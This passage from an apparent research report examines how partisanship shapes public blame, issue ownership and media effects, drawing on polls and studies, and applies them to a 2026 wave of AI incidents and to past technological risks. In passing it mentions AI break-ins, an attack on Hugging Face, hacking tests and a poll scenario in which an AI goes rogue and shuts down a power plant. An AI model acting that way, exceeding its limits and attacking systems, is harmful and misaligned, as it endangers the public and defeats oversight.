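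In one study, party labels led people to put more blame on officials from the other party. When people also saw the officials' job titles, the labels had less effect, and people paid more attention to what each official was responsible for. Even without the titles, the labels affected blame in only five of 14 cases, according to the online appendix to *Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate* (2011), which compares experiments on party cues. With about 100 people seeing each version, the study could easily have missed smaller effects.

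Malhotra (2008) found in *Partisan Polarization and Blame Attribution in a Federal System* that job titles alone moved Democrats' and Republicans' views in the same direction. This is encouraging, but it depends on officials having clear duties. The director of the federal emergency agency plainly had a duty to respond to a hurricane. It is much harder to name an official responsible for supervising OpenAI's hacking tests in July 2026, so after an AI incident people may have little besides party on which to base their judgments.

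Politicians also try to direct the blame. Maestas, Atkeson and colleagues (2008) found in *Shifting the Blame* that national politicians succeeded in presenting the failures after Katrina as the state's fault, although how far people accepted this depended on their existing leanings.

### Agreeing on the facts but not on the culprit

Party loyalty can affect whom people blame for a crisis even when they agree on what happened. Martin Bisgaard showed this for Britain's recession of 2007–9 in *Bias Will Find a Way* (2015), later part of his dissertation, *Perceiving the Unobservable* (2016). Labour was in government, so at first its supporters had reason to think the economy was doing better than its opponents did. Once the crisis was undeniable, almost everyone agreed that the economy had got worse. Labour's supporters then held the government less responsible for the decline, while its opponents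 held it more responsible.

Graham and Singh (2023), in *An Outbreak of Selective Attribution*, found that early in the COVID-19 pandemic Democrats and Republicans moved apart faster over who was at fault than over how dangerous the virus was. They surveyed about 600 Americans every Sunday from March 8 to April 12, 2020. Democrats saw a greater threat from the start, but the perceived threat rose by nearly one point on a five-point scale in both parties. Blame of Trump rose by 24% of the scale among Democrats and by 9% among Republicans.

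Graham and Singh then ran three experiments in which people read either good or bad news about the pandemic that mentioned no politician. People in both parties changed their view of how well the country was doing, by about the same amount. The table shows how much more responsible people held the president after good news than after bad, as a percentage of the scale.

| Date | President | Participants | President's party | Other party |
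|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Trump | 1,059 | +6.0 | −7.0 |
| October 2020 | Trump | 2,504 | +9.9 | −5.9 |
| December 2021 | Biden | 4,484 | +2.7 | −4.0 |

The president's supporters gave him more of the credit when things went well and less of the blame when they went badly. His opponents did the reverse. The effects were modest but appeared under presidents of both parties.

One explanation is that people protect their party, as Kahan's theory would suggest. Graham and Singh prefer a simpler one, that people rely on what they already think of the president's competence. If deaths fall, someone who thinks the president usually makes things better will conclude that he probably helped, and someone who thinks he makes things worse will conclude that they fell despite him. When Graham and Singh tested both explanations in one statistical model, beliefs about competence predicted people's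 answers about five times as strongly as party attachment did. Warning participants that they would have to justify their answers made no difference, although it should have if they had been reasoning carelessly to defend their side. But party loyalty may have shaped their beliefs about the president's competence, as Graham and Singh acknowledge.

Another AI break-in could make Democrats and Republicans equally worried about AI and still leave them further apart politically. A poll about the danger alone would not show that divide.

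### Whom people could blame for an AI incident

The main candidates for blame are the company that built the system, the person who used it, the regulator, the president and a foreign government. The parties would probably disagree more about blaming some of these than others.

Republicans and Democrats will probably differ only mildly over blaming the developer. Large majorities of voters want heavy fines for a company whose AI goes rogue and shuts down a power plant. But Republicans now think better of OpenAI than Democrats do, and Axios reports that the partisan gap has also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Republicans may therefore be slower to blame those companies than Anthropic, which the two parties rated almost equally in May. Those ratings predate the break-ins, and people can blame a company they generally like.

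Few voters would blame only the user. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, just 8% chose to leave all responsibility for illegal acts with users rather than require safety standards. But if a terrorist used AI to plan an attack, people might argue about the attacker's politics or nationality and pay little attention to the software.

People blame regulators along more partisan lines because they judge them partly by who is president. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February, Democrats had less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. People can also blame state governments, so a Republican in California can blame the governor for a failure that a Democrat there blames on Washington. *Are Governors Responsible for the State Economy?* used four surveys to show that voters divide responsibility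 for the economy this way, preferring to blame officials from the other party. *Policy Blame Game* found that during the pandemic, the more strongly people opposed a rule on masks or businesses, the more they blamed the mayor or governor from the other party for it.

The president would divide people most, as Trump did in 2020. His hoax posts make this more likely because Democrats could quote them after a serious accident. Republicans could answer that a private company had lost control of its own product.

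Blaming a foreign state would probably divide the parties least. Graham and Singh found only a slight partisan divergence in how much people blamed China for the pandemic in March and April 2020, even though Trump was trying to shift blame to China. But voters who agreed that another country had carried out an AI attack could still disagree about who had left the United States exposed to it.

### Why an unowned issue invites competition

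Voters also judge which party would handle a problem better in future. Issue ownership is a party's reputation for handling an issue better than its rival. John Petrocik, in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections* (1996), argued that candidates win by making the election about the issues their party owns, such as crime and defence for Republicans or social welfare for Democrats. He also described a temporary advantage, which he called a lease. A party can gain the lead on an issue such as the economy because the other party has governed badly, and lose it when its own record disappoints.

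In *Partisan Priorities* (2013), Patrick Egan concludes that a party comes to own an issue in the long run by making it a priority, passing laws and spending money on it, even if its positions are no more popular and its results no better than the other party's. Democrats could therefore come to own AI safety by prioritizing it for years and, when in power, passing laws and spending money on it, even if many voters disliked some of those laws.

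Ownership also affects what each party wants to talk about. The party without it gains little from news about the issue, which reminds voters of its rival's strength, so it does better to change the subject or play the problem down. If neither party owns the issue, neither has that reason to avoid it, and both can hope to win undecided voters. An early lead could last, because people who believe one party is more competent will interpret later events in its favour.

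Parties can compete over an issue without dividing voters about the danger. In 1960 John F. Kennedy accused the Republicans of letting the Soviet Union get ahead in missiles, and both parties' voters went on fearing Soviet missiles. Politicians who compete to look tougher on AI could likewise keep concern high in both parties. The risk of division is greater once voters trust one party more on the issue, because the other party then has more to gain from calling the danger exaggerated.

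Neither party appeared to own AI as an issue in early 2026. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports on an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 citizens that February and March. In it, 24% thought Kamala Harris and Trump would have handled AI regulation about equally well, compared with only 7% for immigration. The political scientist Matt Levendusky concluded that AI "offers real potential rewards to either party". ScienceBlog goes too far in saying that the partisan gap on regulation almost disappears, since 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans in the survey said the government had done too little.

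Parties may also choose not to compete for voters who distrust AI companies. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, argued in mid-September that neither party was taking advantage of this distrust, and quoted a complaint that the industry spends heavily to defeat anyone who wants regulation.

### Which party voters trusted on AI

In NBC's poll from late February and early March, 20% of voters thought Republicans would handle AI better and 19% thought Democrats would. The Washington Times reported that more than half preferred neither party, with 24% seeing little difference between them and 33% considering both inadequate. A Fox News poll also found voters closely divided.

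The September polls differed on which party voters trust more on AI. The New York Times and Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge (Axios, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Polls by AP-NORC and by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found that people trusted neither party. In the Quinnipiac University poll released on September 29, Democrats led by 13 points. The table compares that lead with voters' answers on other issues.

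| Which party would do better (Quinnipiac) | Democrats | Republicans | Democratic lead | No difference or no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 55% | 31% | 24 | 14% |
| Cost of living | 49% | 36% | 13 | 14% |
| Artificial intelligence | 42% | 29% | 13 | 29% |
| Corruption in government | 45% | 33% | 12 | 22% |
| International conflicts | 48% | 40% | 8 | 12% |
| The economy | 48% | 42% | 6 | 10% |
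| Immigration | 47% | 44% | 3 | 9% |

Democrats were ahead on every issue, even immigration, which Republicans have usually owned. Voters also preferred Democratic control of the House by 12 points, so the Democratic lead on AI was about what one would expect from voters who were unhappy with Republicans in general. In Petrocik's terms, that lead looks more like a lease, or temporary advantage, than ownership. More voters expressed no preference on AI than on any other issue.

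That share was still only half of NBC's 57%, and the way the questions were asked probably explains much of the difference. Quinnipiac counted "no difference" only when voters volunteered it, whereas NBC appears to have offered it as an answer. People with weak opinions often choose a party when they aren't offered another answer. This may also be why the September polls differed so much.

### What the exit polls show about AI

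In the CNN exit poll from the November midterms, voters who called AI and data centers crucial to their vote favoured Democrats by about two to one. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) describes a similar result from Hart Research, in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground races. Climate Power, which published the result, campaigns for climate action.

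Neither figure shows that AI won the Democrats any votes, because both could be the same if it had won none. Suppose 52 of every 100 voters had already decided to vote Democratic and 48 Republican. If 28% of the Democratic voters and 15% of the Republican voters then called AI data centers crucial in an exit poll, that would be about 15 Democratic voters and 7 Republican ones, or two to one, even though nobody had changed their vote.

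These numbers are invented, but the 28% is realistic. Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*, which reports the final CNN data, puts the share at fewer than 3 in 10 voters for Democratic House candidates. Far more of them named government corruption (62%) or the cost of living (59%) as crucial, and 98% disapproved of Trump's presidency. Most people worried about data centers therefore had other reasons to vote Democratic. Some may also have adopted the concern from Democratic candidates they already supported, as Lenz found voters doing with Social Security in 2000.

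According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most people who opposed having a data center in their community voted for Democrats. But most Republicans also opposed one and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. CBS News (2026) describes the election as a referendum on Trump, driven largely by frustration with the economy.

The data center question is also weak evidence of how voters view catastrophic risk, because a voter can oppose a data center over electricity bills, water use or noise without thinking about losing control of AI. CBS found that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters, but the result doesn't show how many of them were thinking about the break-ins.

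To estimate AI's effect on the vote, researchers would need to have interviewed the same people before July and after the election. They could then see whether people who became worried about AI switched to the Democrats more often than people who were equally unhappy about prices and Trump but not worried about AI.

The Democrats won, but about half of their own House voters in the CNN poll thought neither party could handle AI.

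## Partisan news and social media after a crisis

Few Americans saw any damage from the attack on Hugging Face, so almost everyone who knew of it had heard about it through the news or social media. Journalists and hosts can influence an audience's view of such an event in three ways:

- **Selection:** they choose which events to cover. People whose usual channel never mentions the attack have little reason to worry about AI agents.
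- **Framing:** they present the same event differently. One host may call the attack a preview of what more capable systems could do, and another may call it one company's careless test.
- **Party cues:** they pass on where a party's leaders stand.

Selection and framing could divide the parties' supporters even if politicians said nothing, while party cues can do so only after leaders have taken positions. Most coverage mixes all three, so researchers have looked for unusual situations in which they can separate the effects.

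### Two hosts on the same network

In early 2020 the two most popular cable news programmes in the United States ran back to back on Fox News. Their hosts, Tucker Carlson and Sean Hannity, both broadly supported President Trump's agenda and had covered similar topics in similar ways in 2019, but they covered COVID-19 differently. Carlson warned about the virus from late January, when many politicians and experts still expected to contain it, and blamed China. Hannity hardly mentioned it for most of February, then played it down and accused Democrats of using it against Trump. By mid-March, after Trump had declared a national emergency, Hannity was treating the danger as seriously as Carlson.

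*Opinions as Facts* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2022) compared the audiences of Sean Hannity and Tucker Carlson, using an April 3, 2020 survey of 1,045 Republicans aged 55 or older who watched Fox News. Hannity's viewers had changed their behaviour because of the coronavirus four to five days later than other Fox viewers, and Carlson's three to four days earlier. Carlson's viewers were also 11.7 percentage points more likely than other Fox viewers to have changed something before March 1, and Hannity's were 11.2 points less likely.

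Cautious people may have preferred Carlson, so the researchers looked for places where viewers ended up with one host partly by accident. In areas where more people have the television on during Hannity's hour and Fox News is popular, more people will watch his programme. The researchers used the combination of these two factors to estimate the hosts' effect, after controlling for each separately. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between areas) in Hannity's audience relative to Carlson's led to about 26% more COVID-19 deaths by March 28.

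A simpler comparison that adjusted only for county characteristics gave a figure of 4%, and Bursztyn and colleagues regard the simpler estimates as a plausible lower bound. Because the estimates vary so widely, the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The timing also supports that direction. The difference between the hosts' coverage peaked in mid-February, and the difference in viewers' behaviour peaked about two weeks later, followed by differences in cases and then deaths. The effect on cases began to shrink after the hosts' coverage converged.

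Both audiences leaned the same way politically, so party loyalty alone cannot explain why they behaved differently. But the comparison doesn't completely rule out party cues, because Hannity's complaint about Democrats was close to Trump's.

Viewers also treat opinion programmes as sources of fact. In December 2020, Bursztyn and colleagues let about 1,000 Republican Fox viewers and Democratic MSNBC viewers choose one news clip to watch before guessing an official statistic, such as the unemployment rate or the number of COVID-19 cases. About 75% of the Fox viewers and 60% of the MSNBC viewers picked an opinion programme over a straight news one. Raising the prize for a correct answer from $10 to $100 made no difference.

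### Fox News and staying at home

Measuring the effect of a whole network is harder because viewers choose networks that suit them. ProMarket's *The Persuasive Effect of Fox News* (2020) describes one solution. More than 2,000 American cable systems assigned channel numbers partly haphazardly, and lower-numbered channels attract more viewers. Researchers can therefore compare places where Fox News happens to have a low number with places where it has a high one.

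*The Persuasive Effect of Fox News* (Simonov, Sacher and colleagues, 2022) combined this method with location data from about 8 million phones. It found that a 10% increase in Fox viewing in a zip code reduced the share of people staying home by 0.76 percentage points. CNN and MSNBC, which supported lockdowns, may have had a smaller effect in the opposite direction, but those results were inconclusive.

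The estimates shrank as the research progressed. In a 2021 draft, Simonov and colleagues had put the reduction at 1.3 points. Their estimate of the persuasion rate, roughly the share of persuadable viewers whose behaviour the network changed, fell from 33.5–50% in the first working paper to 5.7–28.4% in the 2021 draft.

Another weakness of channel numbers is that a low number may have drawn people to Fox News for years, making them more Republican or less trusting of scientists before the pandemic began. The effect would then come partly from earlier coverage. Bursztyn and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing two hosts on one network. They also note that of two other teams using channel numbers, one found a significant increase in deaths and the other found an increase too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

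### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

*When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) describes an experiment in which the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla recruited 763 people, most of them strong conservatives, who watched an average of 14 hours of Fox News a week. They offered a randomly chosen 40% or so of the participants $15 an hour to watch CNN instead from August 31 to September 25, 2020, and used weekly quizzes to check that they did. This group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week.

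The table compares them with the viewers who did not receive the offer. The first three changes come from Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, and the others come from CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022).

| View after a month of CNN | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Other countries controlled the pandemic better than the US | +6 |
| Joe Biden would end police funding | −6 |
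| Support for voting by mail | +7 |
| Biden's supporters were happy when police officers got shot | −10 |
| The president should focus on violent protesters more than on the virus | −11 |
| Black Lives Matter activists would shot many more police if Biden won | −13 |
| Party identification | No significant change |

Broockman and Kalla attribute much of this to "partisan coverage filtering", which Picot defines in *Priority Theme Spotlight* as networks reporting information selectively, according to whether it helps their side. During the experiment, Fox News barely covered how much higher American infection rates were than other countries'. CNN filtered too. Kalla pointed out that Fox had covered the Abraham Accords, Trump's diplomatic agreements between Israel and Arab states, about 15 times as much as CNN did.

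The viewers accepted new facts from a network they disliked, so partisans don't always reject what the other side reports. They thought less of Trump, but no better of Biden or CNN. Their views on race, policing and climate change hardly changed. CNN's choice of stories and the way it framed them seem to have mattered more than its party cues, although the experiment changed all three at once.

Two months later, most participants had gone back to Fox News and to their old opinions. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction notes that some had recorded Fox programmes to watch later, which may have weakened the effect. According to PoliSciData's *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, the version published in the *Journal of Politics* in 2025 still concludes that sustained viewing of the other side's news taught people facts and moderated their attitudes.

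People rarely switch to news with an opposing slant unless they are paid to. Lempinen (2023) reports in *Love Fox?* that loyal viewers of Fox News, CNN and MSNBC tend to stay with television news that confirms their views. But a partisan channel's audience may include people it can persuade. Broockman and Kalla (2025) argue in *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption* that people may start watching a channel for nonpolitical reasons and keep watching out of habit, without fully sharing its slant.

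### Changing people's social media feeds

Television studies suggest that coverage can change beliefs, but the largest experiments on social media found much less effect. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta, Facebook's owner, to change the feeds of some of 23,377 volunteers from September 24 to December 23, 2020. The change reduced posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the volunteer's political leaning to 36.2% of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group.

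The change had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Related experiments on Facebook and Instagram that restricted reshared posts, removed political ads or showed posts in chronological order also found no effect on polarization.

Meta's involvement is an obvious reason for suspicion, but the academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. There are better objections to reading these results as proof that feeds don't matter:

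- Civic posts made up only 6.9% of the median user's feed, and news 6.7%. Most of what replaced the like-minded posts came from politically neutral sources, so participants saw only slightly more from the other side.
- Participants had already lived through years of partisan argument, and the experiment began six weeks before a presidential election. Opinions on a new danger might be easier to change.
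- *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review, points out that changing an algorithm alters how people interact, as well as what each individual sees. An experiment that changes a few thousand separate feeds misses what would happen if everyone's friends saw different posts too.
- Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, so a small effect could have escaped them.

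Later experiments found effects within that limit. When Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to push hostile partisan posts down the feeds of X users for ten days, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by 2.1 degrees on the 100-point feeling thermometer. According to *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), moving such posts up the feed had the opposite effect.

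In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test of five alternative feeds with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. One feed promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and another added reliable news. Taken together, the alternative feeds narrowed the thermometer gap by about 1.5 degrees, which equals roughly two and a half years of the long-run increase in the United States. On their full index of affective polarization, the effect was 0.027 standard deviations, less than a quarter of the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out.

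Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a feed for everyone, partly because their extension worked only on desktop computers. They found no effect on news knowledge or on support for partisan violence. All these experiments concerned existing party conflicts, so they provide little evidence of how feeds shape opinion on an unfamiliar risk in the weeks after a disaster.

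### Coverage of the AI warnings in September 2026

No available content analysis compares how conservative and liberal American outlets covered the September warnings. The media analysis firm CARMA examined 6,006 articles about AI from 500 leading outlets, but its sample spanned 45 countries and ended in June, before the first break-in. The Social Science Research Council lists a 2024 study by Mitts and Raviv that analysed American coverage of AI and the cues elites gave the public. The study also tested how messages about racial bias in automated decisions, job losses and the social effects of language models changed support for regulation. The listing gives no results, and none of the three themes is catastrophic risk.

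A few articles can still illustrate the three kinds of influence, though they cannot show what is typical. Eastman (2026), *Trump Calls AI Panic the Next Climate Change Hoax*, on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, repeated the president's comparison, and Eastman herself referred to "the climate change hoax." A RedState article reproduced three of Trump's posts and largely agreed with them. Its writer granted that there were legitimate concerns about AI, mostly over data centers' energy use, but thought that doomsayers were generally wrong and that AI in Russian, Chinese or Iranian hands was a greater worry. Both articles gave readers Trump's cue along with reasons to accept it.

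Blaze Media, also conservative, instead stressed in its article on the Politico poll that both sides shared the fear. It described the warnings from Anthropic's employees and chief executive, but cautioned that public fear doesn't make the danger real. It attributed Trump's opposition to his wish to lead the AI race and did not mention the hoax posts. Neither Blaze Media nor RedState mentioned the attack on Hugging Face, the event that gave the warnings much of their force.

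The progressive site Common Dreams reported in a headline that 63% of Americans feared AI could end humanity. The conservative outlet Blaze Media reported a Politico poll with the same total, so both outlets were probably using the same poll to show that the fear was widespread. A Los Angeles Times column contrasted the public's wish for AI safety with Trump's opposition, which gives Democrats a reason to see the issue as a party fight.

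The effect of partisan news and social media also depends on whom people trust. Li, Zheng and Xu (2025), in *Ingredients of "a confusing cocktail"*, surveyed 981 American adults and found that trust predicted opinions of AI better than media use did. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 adults from July 29 to August 10, 45% of Republicans and 18% of Democrats thought media reporting was rarely or never based on facts. A careful newspaper investigation of an AI accident would therefore start with less credibility among Republicans than among Democrats, regardless of Trump's opinion of it.

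### Whether media can start a split without leaders

Carlson's programme is the best evidence that media figures can shape belief in a danger without waiting for politicians. In February 2020 he contradicted reassurances about COVID-19 from both Trump and leading Democrats, and his viewers became cautious earlier. Hosts who disagreed about AI could similarly divide their audiences while politicians were still undecided.

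Partisan hosts' direct effect on a whole party would probably be modest. If a quarter of Republicans regularly watched hosts who lowered their concern about AI by 11 points, about the size of the difference among Hannity's viewers, Republican concern would fall by about 3 points (11 × 0.25). By comparison, The Economist's poll after Trump's hoax posts found a party gap of 24 points. Hosts could have a larger indirect effect by influencing politicians or other journalists, which Broockman and Kalla's experiment was not designed to measure.

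A split that starts in the media may also close quickly. Hannity and Carlson disagreed sharply for only about six weeks, and the CNN viewers' new opinions faded within two months. Canadians followed much of the same American news, but their own leaders agreed about the virus, and party supporters barely differed in the first months. The evidence suggests that partisan media can create a small gap over an unfamiliar danger, but a wide and lasting one usually requires leaders to take opposite sides.

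None of the American studies tests this directly, because party leaders were already arguing when each took place. AI offered a better chance to test it before September 2026. Democratic concern was rising by June, when the parties' leaders were fighting over data centers and state laws but not yet over whether AI could destroy humanity. Comparing conservative and liberal outlets' coverage from those months could show whether it diverged before voters' views did.

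## Technological risks that did not divide the parties

If lasting splits usually require leaders to take opposite sides, it helps to look at dangers over which American leaders could have done so but mostly didn't. In each case, there were possible opponents of action with money or principles at stake. Some changed their minds, some lost an argument in private, and some delayed action for years without making the issue partisan.

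### The ozone layer

In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol sprays, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by the end of the century.

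Some of the treaty's strongest opponents worked for President Reagan. Declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) show that Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and officials from several departments questioned the science and resisted the deeper cuts. One White House aide warned that the administration could find itself allied with Germany's Green Party. A conservative who wanted to make ozone a party issue could have used the same argument.

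The State Department and the EPA won the dispute over CFCs with arguments that suited a conservative administration. Reagan's own Council of Economic Advisers, which was initially sceptical of regulation, estimated that freezing CFC use and then cutting it by 20% would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, and that the benefits would be about 100 times the costs. The State Department added that without a treaty, the courts would probably force the EPA to restrict American companies alone. On June 24, 1987, Reagan sided with the two agencies on every disputed point.

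Time's *Don Hodel's Ray-Ban Plan* describes how Hodel had already been publicly ridiculed for suggesting hats and sunglasses as an alternative to the treaty. The White House deliberately kept Reagan's decision quiet, so Republican voters saw no open break between the president and his conservative advisers. The Senate approved the treaty 83–0 in March 1988 after two minutes of debate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Ratifies Pact on Ozone*.

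DuPont, the largest CFC producer, fought regulation in the 1970s, warning that industries tied to CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, explain why it changed its position. Public alarm and a ban had ended most American use of CFCs in aerosols, leaving the industry with too many factories and low prices. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals could make them, but customers would not switch while the old chemicals were available. DuPont publicly supported international limits in September 1986 and announced a complete phaseout ten days after the Senate vote.

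DuPont's scientists had also concluded in 1986 that growing CFC production would damage the ozone layer, so profit was not the only motive. Customers had little reason to resist because CFCs were a small part of a refrigerator's price. Maxwell and Briscoe doubted that climate policy would be as easy, since its costs would fall heavily on particular industries.

In September 1995, three months before American CFC production was due to end, two Republicans, House Majority Whip Tom DeLay and Representative John Doolittle, proposed bills to delay or cancel the phaseout. AIP's *Representatives Question Science Behind CFC Phaseout* (1995) describes a hearing where witnesses disputed the science of ozone loss, much as sceptics were disputing climate science. But the spokesman for a 250-member industry alliance defended the science. The phaseout went ahead, and DeLay had little to offer companies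 that had already paid for the change.

### Aviation safety

In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Two years later, Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Airlines and manufacturers often resist particular safety rules because of the cost, but they also lose customers when people are afraid to fly. Members of Congress from both parties fly often.

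The system also gives investigators some distance from politics. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes but does not write the rules. By law, no more than three of its five members can belong to the same party. Since 1976, pilots and controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to a NASA programme, so regulators can learn about a hazard before anyone dies and without first deciding whom to punish.

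Congress still has to act on what investigators find. After a commuter plane crashed near Buffalo in 2009 and killed 50 people, Congress tightened the rules on pilot training and experience without a recorded vote in either chamber. Regional airlines have since complained that the experience rule makes it hard to find pilots, but the complaint is shared mostly by communities that fear losing flights, whichever party they vote for.

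Politicians can blame the other party for a disaster even when both parties agree on the danger. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The next day, before investigators had established a cause, President Trump blamed diversity policies and his Democratic predecessors. The dispute was over fault, and nobody denied that the crash exposed a danger. Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, later backed the same bill on aircraft tracking equipment.

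### The Year 2000 computer problem

Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Engineers feared failures in banking, electricity and other services. When Congress held its first hearing in April 1996, the estimated cost of repairs was $30 billion for the federal government and up to $600 billion worldwide, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Year 2000 Problem*.

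Companies had reason to object to the cost of Year 2000 repairs. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* reports that AT&T's estimate of its repair costs had tripled from $300 million to $900 million, and that six large financial institutions expected to spend over $2.4 billion combined. But the money each company spent mainly protected that company, and the deadline could not be moved. Robert Bennett, a Republican, chaired the committee, and Christopher Dodd, a Democrat, was his deputy.

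The parties did divide over lawsuits. In 1999 the House voted on a bill to limit claims against companies whose systems failed. Republicans supported it 208 to 9 and Democrats opposed it 180 to 28, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 128*. The medical newsletter article *Y2K update* reports that people saw this as a fight between business interests, which mainly funded Republicans, and trial lawyers, who mostly supported Democrats. The two groups had been fighting over lawsuits for years.

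A compromise ended the fight within two months. The Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 775, Year 2000 Readiness and Responsibility Act* (1999) lists provisions that the negotiators dropped, including one that could have made people who rejected a settlement pay the other side's legal fees. The final version passed the Senate 81–18 and the House 404–24 (The Gray Sheet's *Y2K liability legislation*). President Clinton signed it but kept his party's position on the wider dispute, adding that his signature "in no way reflects support" for similar liability limits elsewhere (Clinton 1999, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*).

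Few serious Y2K failures occurred, even in countries that had prepared much less, and some people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. Bennett replied that the press had missed some problems overseas because embarrassed victims kept quiet (Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*). Neither party had much to gain from the argument, since both had supported the repairs.

### Genetic discrimination

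As genetic tests became common in the 1990s, people worried that employers might refuse to hire someone with a high risk of disease, or that health insurers might charge that person more. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 prohibited both. It passed the Senate 95–0 and the House 414–1, and George W. Bush signed it.

The law was harder to pass than these votes make it look. Louise Slaughter, a Democratic representative, introduced a version in 1995. Employers and insurers argued that it would invite lawsuits and duplicate existing law. The Senate passed versions unanimously in 2003 and 2005, but Republican leaders in the House never brought them to a vote. After Democrats won the House, one Republican senator, Tom Coburn, held up the bill for months. The final version gave employers and insurers more protection from lawsuits and did not cover life, disability or long-term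 care insurance.

Opponents had little hope of winning an open argument, because anyone can carry a harmful gene and few voters want their employer to know if they do. Supporters could also promise that protection from genetic discrimination would encourage people to take useful tests. Documented cases of such discrimination were rare, so most supporters were acting on a fear of what could happen.

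The agreement weakened when the subject became tied to the long argument over health insurance and employers' costs, which included workplace wellness programmes. In 2017 a House committee approved a bill that would have let employers put more pressure on workers to share genetic information through these programmes. All 22 Republicans who voted supported the bill and all 17 Democrats opposed it. It never became law.

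### Genetically modified food

Americans disagree about genetically modified food, but not along party lines. In a 2014 Pew survey, 37% of American adults thought it was safe to eat, compared with 88% of the scientists surveyed. In 2016, Pew found that about four in ten people in each party thought it was worse for health than other food.

Critics of genetically modified crops have come from different political traditions. Some distrust large seed companies, some object to tampering with nature, and some want to know what they are feeding their children. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic, sought the Democratic presidential nomination in 2023 and joined Trump's cabinet two years later. Administrations of both parties approved the crops, and farm states elect senators from both parties, so voters received no consistent partisan cue.

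Labelling of genetically modified food became a political issue when Vermont required it in 2016. Food companies wanted one national rule instead of 50 state rules. Pat Roberts, a Republican senator from Kansas, and Debbie Stabenow, a Democrat from Michigan, wrote a bill that overrode Vermont's law but required companies to disclose modified ingredients, which they could do with a code that shoppers scanned. The Senate passed it 63–30, with opponents in both parties. Supporters of labelling got less than they wanted, and the public still disagreed with scientists about whether modified food was safe.

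### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, and most studies have found little or no effect on health, but the accident frightened the country. President Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, visited the plant within days and appointed a commission, which criticized both the company and the federal regulator. The industry set up its own inspection body the same year.

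The parties then moved partly apart on nuclear power. In 1980 the Democratic platform promised to retire nuclear plants as other fuels became available, while the Republican platform called for more of them. Opponents of nuclear power had close ties to the environmental movement, which was becoming more Democratic. But Carter never turned against the technology, and construction unions, a Democratic constituency, wanted the jobs. High costs had already led companies to cancel reactors.

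The partisan gap on nuclear energy has remained moderate. In a 2023 Gallup poll, about six in ten Republicans and just under half of Democrats favoured it. Climate change has given Democrats a reason to reconsider nuclear energy, because reactors produce almost no carbon dioxide. In 2024 the Senate voted 88–2 for a law to speed up the licensing of new reactors.

### AI measures that passed with both parties

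Some AI risks have not divided the parties either. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsored it, Melania Trump campaigned for it, and several large technology companies supported it. It passed the Senate without a recorded vote and the House by 409–2. Civil liberties groups warned that people could misuse it to remove lawful speech, but few legislators wanted to defend the images.

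The Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill was closer to a dispute over AI safety. The House had approved a ten-year moratorium without any Democratic votes. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* lists 40 state attorneys general among the moratorium's opponents. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Cruz to shorten it to five years and exempt some state laws, but the deal collapsed, and she and Cantwell then proposed removing it.

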